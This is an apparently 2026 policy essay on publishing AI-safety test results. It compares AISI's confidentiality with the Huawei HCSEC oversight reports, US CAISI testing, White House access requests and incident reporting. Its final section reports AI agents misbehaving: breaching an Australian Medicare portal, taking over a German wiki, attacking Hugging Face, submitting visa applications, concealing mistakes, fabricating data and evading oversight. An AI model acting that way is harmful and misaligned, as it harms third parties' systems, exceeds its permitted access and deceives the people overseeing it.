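Nobody could tell the even year from the uneven year by looking only at the total. In the even year, every company does most of what AISI asks, and an MP might reasonably ask why a quarter of the requests are still open. In the uneven year, three companies complete 29 of their 30 requests (97%) and the fourth all but ignores AISI, so the voluntary system is working for three companies and has failed for one.

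If AISI published each company's completion rate under a code letter, everyone could see that company Z had made 10% of the fixes AISI requested. An MP could then ask the minister whether Z had released its model with the nine remaining weaknesses, what reasons Z had given and what the government had done next. The minister could answer without naming Z.

The rates could mislead because some requests matter more than others. A company could fix nine trivial faults and leave the one that helps with a biological weapon. AISI would have to separate serious weaknesses from minor ones. It should also separate repairs it has retested from those it has only heard about. Developers should get credit when they have a good reason to decline, such as withdrawing the model. Publishing a rate might also tempt AISI to send only the requests it expects companies to accept.

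### How long the code would last

With so few companies, the code would be weak. An outsider who knew only which four companies had taken part would have a one-in-four chance of guessing which was Z. Each company knows its own results, so X could rule itself out and would have a one-in-three chance. If W and X shared what they knew, only two candidates would remain, and if Y joined them, all three would know which company was Z.

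A company that had completed all ten requests would have a strong reason to say so in its next safety document, without coordinating with the others. Once W, X and Y had done so, readers could identify Z by its silence. The government could forbid companies to reveal their scores, but that would stop them from publishing good news about safety, an odd result for a measure meant to improve transparency.

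Other details would also identify companies. Real request counts would not be round numbers, and outsiders already know roughly how many vulnerabilities AISI found in OpenAI's safeguards. If a coded table for that period showed one company with 13 requests and three with four or five, most readers could quickly guess which was OpenAI. Even the Trends Report contains a clue about its unnamed models. AISI credited the progress in safeguards to several companies' new protections and gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's as examples. That does not prove that either company made the stronger Model B, but it narrows the list of likely candidates.

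AISI could make the companies harder to identify by publishing percentages without the number of requests. Changing the codes every year would also help, but then nobody could see whether Z had improved. AISI could also publish a single sentence, such as "one of four companies completed fewer than half of its requests". That would be enough to alert Parliament and would give outsiders fewer details to match against companies' own statements, though the companies could still work out which one it was by elimination.

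How much this matters depends on who works out which company Z is. If customers or journalists do, Z will be embarrassed, and the prospect of embarrassment may persuade it to fix the weaknesses. It is more dangerous if an attacker learns that Z has nine known weaknesses it has not fixed, although the attacker would still have to find them.

Software security researchers have long dealt with this problem by setting deadlines. They often report a flaw privately to the maker and give it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in September 2025 it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices could apply to AI safeguards. For remediation requests, a deadline could apply only to publishing the completion rates, and the technical details could stay private. Z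 would then have three months to fix its nine weaknesses before its completion rate became public.

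## Huawei's code in Britain: secret testing with public annual reports

From 2015 to 2021, a British government board published a yearly assessment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, whose products were being tested in secret. The main secret was Huawei's source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. The reports named the company, described flaws in its engineering and recorded whether it had made the repairs it promised. AISI publishes no similar reports about AI developers.

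### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

BT signed a contract in 2005 to put Huawei equipment in its network. British intelligence later warned that China might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed that the company would open a secure building in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where vetted British staff would look for such weaknesses. They called it the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or HCSEC.

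Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 by 2020. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored their security clearances, at the same level that intelligence officers need.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see secret material, had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned that Huawei did, it objected to what it called a "self-policing arrangement". Its *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. The committee also found that Huawei did not begin to release all the code the centre needed until March 2012, and that only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment used the centre.

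Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre and decided that its staff should stay on Huawei's payroll. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and he thought outsiders would struggle to get the same access to its code and engineers. To compensate for Huawei paying the staff, the National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) proposed an oversight board, an annual review and an independent audit. The government published only the executive summary, according to its page for the National Security Adviser's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013).

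### The board and its auditors

Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cybersecurity, chaired the Oversight Board from 2014, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members included more Huawei managers, the head of the centre, officials from several departments, and executives from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

The members, who included Huawei executives, agreed the reports unanimously. This made the criticism hard for Huawei to dispute. Unanimity may also have softened the wording, but outsiders had no way to check whether it did.

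Each year the accountants Ernst & Young sent vetted staff to check whether Huawei's headquarters could put pressure on the centre. The government paid for the audit, which covered budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the handling of results. The auditors never found a major problem, but they found small ones that an outsider would have missed. In the first audit they learned that Huawei's British management had been setting the testers' bonuses and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. In 2019 Huawei received three test reports before the government and the operators did. All three concerned low-impact faults, and the centre changed its software to prevent another early release.

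GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assessed the quality of the testing, while the auditors did not. The NCSC's chief executive also chaired the board, so the technical work had no independent examiner.

### What the public saw

The board published the number of products the centre had examined, the kinds of fault it found, the progress of repairs, the main audit findings and an overall verdict. It withheld the code, the full audit reports and the details an attacker would need to exploit a particular flaw. It also left some of Huawei's customers unnamed. In 2018, for example, it disclosed that one operator had installed a text-messaging system despite problems the centre had reported, and had still not upgraded it a year later.

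The NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei learned more than the public did. When the centre found a fault, it normally told all three at the same time. If the fault was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the British side protected itself, as it did in 2019. The annual report went to the National Security Adviser, who passed copies to the National Security Council and the Intelligence and Security Committee. The board wrote that its reports needed no confidential annex, so the public and ministers read the same overall assessment.

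Under the board's rules, Huawei could argue that a matter was commercially sensitive, and the board would take this into account as long as it could still report the risks to British networks. Ministers who refused to discuss Grok cited commercial sensitivities without setting any such condition.

### Matching the tested code to the installed code

All the later reports include a finding about the link between the source code that HCSEC's staff read and the binaries that British networks ran. A binary is the machine-readable version of source code, which a program called a compiler produces so that equipment can use it. Unless the centre could show that the source code it read had produced those binaries, it might have been inspecting code that nobody used.

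The centre first tried to make this match in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code. Even so, the board advised in 2015 that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", and HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion. Someone who read only those conclusions would have had little idea how basic the gap was.

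The HCSEC Oversight Board changed its verdict in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), offering "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. Huawei had by then sent the missing code, three months early. But when its engineers tried to rebuild four products from source, their process did not give the same result each time. After a great deal of work, they got consistent results for one product. The board expected Huawei to do the same for all its British products by mid-2020.

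A year later no operator had been able to install the one product that worked, because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had described many of the underlying faults in 2016 and Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC now wanted Huawei to redesign the whole process.

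By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) counted this as progress but noted that Huawei was doing the work as a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised to do the same for every official release sold to British carriers from December 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) judged Huawei's work on this to be in line with expectations.

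### The $2 billion repair programme

The code itself was also poor. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The testers also found instructions that made the name of a safe function call an unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

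In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product. Huawei got a week's extension, then sent a document that mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. The NCSC and the operators gave it another four weeks and saw no real progress. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software throughout the company. The board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It concluded that Huawei had made "no material progress" that year.

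The next two reports showed more progress on individual repairs than on the wider change Huawei had promised. Many circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's normal support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% a year later. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but it saw "no overall improvement" that year in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

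An incident in 2019 shows why someone has to check each repair. The centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. The NCSC required Huawei to patch them, rewrite the faulty code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei delivered the patch on time, but the patch introduced a new command that could switch off some of the product's defences. Huawei also rewrote only part of the faulty code. Anyone who only counted completed patches would have recorded a success. The centre caught the new problem because it could examine the repaired product. AISI can do this kind of retest only while a developer keeps giving it access.

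### What the reports led to

The NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in Britain, but it regarded this as a last resort and did it once in 2019. The board had no power over what operators bought, and its influence came mostly from customers and publicity. The reports helped operators protect their networks, and Huawei announced its $2 billion programme after the board and the NCSC had pressed it for a plan for months.

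Publication also let outsiders check the company's claims. Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 report confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its technology. The report had not confirmed this. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found, but it also could not be confident that the code it had examined was the code in use.

Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G networks followed US sanctions and political pressure, and should not be credited to the reports. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the government decided to let Huawei stay, but capped its share and barred it from the most sensitive parts. The department in charge had said it would consider the HCSEC Oversight Board's findings alongside other evidence. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips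 made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer give enough assurance about some future products, and in July the government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G by 2027. The Trump administration and many Conservative MPs had already been pressing for a ban. The board said it had no input into the 2020 decisions.

Because Huawei owned the centre, the 2019 US restrictions also applied to it and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to get around the restrictions.

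The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then gave ministers a power they had lacked, to order operators to stop using a supplier's equipment. In October 2022 they used it to make the removal of Huawei's equipment legally binding.

### Parliamentarians who can see secrets

The Intelligence and Security Committee's 2013 inquiry shows what cleared parliamentarians can find out. Officials had known of Huawei's interest in the BT contract since 2003 but did not tell ministers about the security concerns until 2006, a year after BT signed. The Cabinet Office first said that the government could not block the deal. When the committee persisted, the Cabinet Office admitted that the government did have the power, and that officials had known this but feared harm to trade and diplomacy. An MP asking written questions would probably have received only the first answer.

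The Justice and Security Act 2013 sets the committee's current rules. The committee has nine members from the Commons and the Lords, none of them ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each House votes on its own members, and the committee elects its chair. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and other security work listed in a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister. These bodies must give the committee what it asks for unless a minister vetoes the request. It generally cannot investigate ongoing operations.

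The committee sends each report to the Prime Minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work, but the report must disclose that something is missing. Asterisks usually mark the gaps. In the Huawei report, which came out just before the new rules took effect, one numbered paragraph and one of the conclusions each consist only of three asterisks. Readers can tell that the committee reached a conclusion there, but not what it was.

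Critics think the Prime Minister has too much control over the committee. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it until after the December election, and the report could not be published until a new committee was in place the following July. Johnson's government had wanted Chris Grayling as chair. When Julian Lewis won with opposition votes, the Conservatives expelled him from their parliamentary party. The committee also ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early, in 2018, because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

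Even when the committee gets everything it asks for, secrecy prevents its members from telling other MPs what they have seen, so Parliament has to trust nine people instead of a minister. That is still an improvement, because some of the nine belong to the opposition and all of them can compare a minister's account with the documents.

A similar committee could find out which company made the weak Model A in AISI's Trends Report, and whether that company fixed the problem. The Act does not name AISI, but the Prime Minister and the committee could add AISI's security work to the memorandum without new legislation. An ordinary select committee can demand papers, but it has no comparable arrangement for handling secret ones.

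### How far the comparison goes

Much of the Huawei scheme would suit AI. It kept commercial secrets inside a small group while the public learned whether repairs were happening. Huawei kept cooperating after two damning reports, and the NCSC wrote in 2020 that, as far as it knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities it was discussing in Britain. This suggests that public criticism need not drive a company away or help attackers.

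Matching the tested code to the released code is also a problem with AI, because AISI often tests an early copy of a model that the developer may retrain before release. Checking that the main file has not changed should be much easier than it was with Huawei, because a developer could give AISI a digital fingerprint of the file it releases. But the fingerprint would not cover the filters and hidden instructions that a chatbot also depends on, which the company can change at any time.

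Huawei had stronger reasons than leading AI developers do to accept testing and public reports. It wanted to keep selling to British operators, and it used its British record to reassure other governments. Leading AI developers have less to lose in Britain and can sell there without passing any test, so a report as harsh as the 2019 one on Huawei could lead them to end AISI's early access.

Naming Huawei also revealed nothing, since everyone knew the centre tested its equipment. The reports did not rank Huawei against competitors, because no other supplier went through the same process. A board for AI would have to cover several rival developers, so its reports would encourage the comparisons that AISI avoided in its Trends Report.

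Another difference is that AI companies replace their leading models within months, so an annual report might describe a model that few people still use. The NCSC wanted the centre to look at each relevant Huawei product at least every two years, and the same equipment could stay in a network for much longer. A report on AI would stay useful for longer if it concentrated on the developer. The Huawei reports are still useful for judging whether the company kept its promises, long after the software they examined went out of date.

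## American federal testing and the 2026 request to hold models back from Britain

Huawei let British staff inspect its code because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. AISI, by contrast, depends on the goodwill of American developers and, as became clear in September 2026, on the White House. American officials had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. By then, the US government's testers had largely stopped publishing their results.

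### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

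NIST summarised the agreements in its May announcement but did not reproduce them. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback. The summary leaves out details a legislator would want, such as how long CAISI gets with a model, whether a company must offer every model, and whether the company can veto publication of the results. Britain has at least published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

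Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

President Trump's order of June 2026 added the voluntary 30-day review for models with strong hacking abilities. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by 10 September.

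### Named Chinese models, unnamed American ones

CAISI has been most open about Chinese models. It has published assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, of Kimi K3. It also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, under a headline saying that the evaluation "Finds Shortcomings and Risks". For American models before release, the public has mostly been given a running total without names.

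Like AISI, CAISI has no early access to lose when it names models that anyone can download. It also has a competitive reason to name them, which AISI lacks. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims of the agreements, and a public account of DeepSeek's faults helps American companies compete with DeepSeek. The findings may still be right, but a customer who reads them learns about the weaknesses of Chinese products without seeing what CAISI found in unreleased American ones.

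Even this limited publishing shrank in 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed unnamed sources' claim that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, called for CAISI to resume publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why CAISI no longer published information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). Khanna was objecting to an omission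 from CAISI's latest work, which suggests that it was still publishing a little about Chinese models that summer.

The two men wrote to different people. Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only copied in Lutnick. That may have been the better choice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing an October story in The Information, reports that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios that spring to help manage CAISI, and that three senior CAISI officials were moving to the White House to report to them. CAISI formally answered to the Commerce Secretary, but a member of Congress who wanted to know why it had gone quiet had to guess who had made the decision.

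CAISI also had no settled director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Critics of the White House's growing role worry that the White House could mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think its involvement might bring the centre more influence and money, according to an Associated Press report republished by ABC News.

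Besides writing letters, a congressional committee can subpoena documents and hear classified evidence behind closed doors, which would let it examine a test without publishing the details. The majority party controls those subpoenas, so Khanna could not issue one himself.

### The Freedom of Information Act and company secrets

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and can sue if the agency refuses or misses the deadline. The Act's fourth exemption protects trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court held that information is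 confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

A developer's description of its filters, given to CAISI under a promise of secrecy, would almost certainly qualify for the American exemption for commercial information. CAISI's own test results are a harder case because the government produced them, but an agency could still withhold the parts that would reveal what the company had supplied. Unlike Britain's exemption for commercial interests, the American one does not require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Since 2016, American agencies have had to foresee some harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it, which is a weaker check than Britain's.

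An agency also normally warns a company before releasing information the company has marked as confidential, and the company can object and then sue to stop the release. An official who discloses trade secrets without authority can go to prison. Separate exemptions cover classified material, such as the government's hacking benchmarks, and the government's internal discussions before a decision.

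Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has tried to use the Act to see the secret testing framework. Hale (2026) reported its lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The group reached an agreement with the government later that month, but Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy had asked about the rules for the tests. Anyone seeking a particular model's results would probably face the developer's objections as well.

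### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

For months, the White House had been taking more control over who could use the most capable models. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations they gave special access to their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

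In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and limited it to a set of American organisations. It did not give the model to AISI, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad, as soon as possible.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to that week's launches and counted it as AISI's second setback of the month, after Mythos 5.1.

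Politico reported that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official told the newspaper that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

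On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered questions from Reuters, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Most of this account depends on people who would not give their names:

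| What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | Henry de Zoete, AISI's director |
| The White House asked both companies to hold new models back | Two unnamed people, one of them a senior US official, to Politico; an unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
| The aim was to secure American systems first | The unnamed US official |
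| Anthropic was complying | Politico, which wrote that it appeared to be |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph |

Officials from both governments described the request, so it is well supported. The evidence for the reversal is weaker, and it is unclear whether OpenAI complied with the request. By December AISI had test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, so it had kept or regained some access, though not necessarily before release.

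### How much a delay matters

The American reason had some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to every system with those flaws, and a government may want to repair its own systems before more people have the model. American officials could also have cited AISI's testing incident that summer. But AISI was asking only to examine the models, and with a much larger budget than CAISI's, it might have found weaknesses that the Americans missed.

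A rule that America tests first can also leave Britain unable to test before release. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model 30 days before launch and CAISI uses all 30. AISI can still test the public version, but it has lost the chance to get a weakness fixed before release, and perhaps also access to the version without safeguards. Testing in both countries at once would avoid this, as the two institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

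The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check. Narayan told the Commons in May that AISI had engaged with Anthropic on the original Mythos before deployment. The Americans may have gone first then too and still left AISI enough time. If they did not go first, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

### What Parliament could find out

AISI's agreements are with developers, but the White House could interrupt them, apparently without needing to issue an order. Anthropic and OpenAI need Washington's goodwill for much more than testing, including permission to offer their strongest models to partners. If their promises to AISI are voluntary and the American government objects, they have every reason to side with the government that can do them more harm. The statutory access power that a Commons committee proposed in November would change that incentive,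 but it could leave a company facing contradictory demands from two governments.

British ministers' refusal to discuss individual models made the loss harder to see. If an MP had asked on 23 September whether AISI had tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its launch, Narayan would have declined to comment, assuming he kept to his policy. He would have given the same answer if AISI had spent a month with the model, so the MP could not have told whether the arrangement was working or had just broken down.

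Anthropic's own announcement made clear that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to it. His acknowledgement did no obvious damage, which weakens the case for refusing to confirm whether AISI has access to a model. But neither statement disclosed that the White House had asked two companies to hold back new models as a matter of policy. MPs learned that from Politico, and learned of the reversal from the Telegraph two days before they questioned AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic in public.

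Ministers could have told Parliament, without naming a model, that a foreign government had asked developers to delay AISI's access. This would have given competitors nothing useful. It might have irritated Washington at a delicate moment, since Burnham met Trump in New York on the day of the launches, but a confidential briefing to a committee would have addressed that diplomatic concern.

### The White House Accord

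While the dispute with Britain continued, the White House made new requests of the companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The signatories promised independent audits and stronger internal controls.

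The accord has no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have independent board members meet to review its compliance.

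No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every date without its auditors finishing anything. The companies have to announce only the timetable for technical controls. The deadlines do not require them to publish an audit or show one to CAISI or Congress. The companies choose their own auditors. In the Huawei scheme, the British government paid for the annual audit, and the Oversight Board published the main findings, favorable or not.

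### The task force's demand for incident reports

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In its first action, on 9 October, it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model prompted the demand by submitting visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

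Unlike the accord, the demand applied to companies whether or not they had signed anything. But to create a legal duty for private companies or fine them for staying silent, a presidential task force needs a law passed by Congress or an agency that already has the power. The demand also came with no public commitment to publish the reports, so officials may learn much more about incidents while Congress and the public depend on what officials or companies choose to disclose.

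Some members of the task force have powers of their own. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, is chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC could investigate an AI company, which gives companies a reason to cooperate with the task force.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC was already investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law in an inquiry that began that summer, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding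 AI safety probe*, 2026).

These demands are legally binding. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt. Neither CAISI nor AISI has such power.

The FTC can use what it finds only for certain purposes, such as acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could pursue a company that promised customers a safeguard it did not have, but a company that made no promises would be harder to pursue, even if its model was more dangerous. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order that changes the company's conduct, and then penalties if the company violates the order.

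The FTC generally keeps documents it obtains by compulsion confidential during an investigation, and they are exempt from freedom of information requests. If the FTC sues or settles, it normally publishes the complaint or the proposed order, which would identify the company and describe what the company did wrong. If it closes the case, the public may learn very little. The law on the FTC's confidentiality does not let it withhold such documents from a congressional committee, but it has to tell the company that the committee has asked for them.

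## The incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

Before the American task force demanded incident reports in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that AI agents they were running had acted against real people or computer systems. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. Few of these disclosures were incident reports, because most went to the organisations affected or to the public. When OpenAI had to notify a government, it emailed a public inbox.

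### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days later.

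Much of this account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The timeline below combines Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents, with the Guardian's dates as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

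| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
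| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI says it found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In its email, it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

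Albanese called the breach unacceptable, described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

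OpenAI also disclosed more privately than publicly about what the agent had written to the server. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account did not corroborate, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). But OpenAI had already told Services Australia by email that the model had created "a small test file on the server". The government and OpenAI both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

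Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. Even so, Services Australia took 12 days to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing in its first message. The AI Safety Institute, an obvious body to receive such a notice, learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

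### Whether OpenAI missed a legal deadline

No Australian reporting law appears to have covered OpenAI. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the regulator and the people affected about a breach that is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents on their own systems. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach, not on the company whose software caused it. The privacy duty probably did not apply to Services Australia either, since nobody found evidence that the agent had reached personal records.

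The European Union and California set deadlines for reporting some AI incidents, but only to their own authorities. OpenAI therefore seems to have been very late without breaching any duty to notify Australia. The Australian government said it would investigate whether the intrusion itself was legal.

### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI began disclosing incidents more regularly after Reuters exposed one. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet, according to the Reuters reporter Raphael Satter. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters published the story.

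On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the framework behind them, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. This definition is broad, since none of these has to cause harm.

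*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The company rated two of the latest four "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

These reports went to the public, but OpenAI applied its own framework and wrote the accounts itself. The Hugging Face attack got more outside scrutiny. Two independent firms published technical reports on it in August alongside OpenAI's, though some matters stayed undisclosed (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had asked OpenAI for its logs. On 2 September he told Altman that the company had not released them and that its response was "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Casar (2026)). Like Khanna, he could not subpoena the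 logs.

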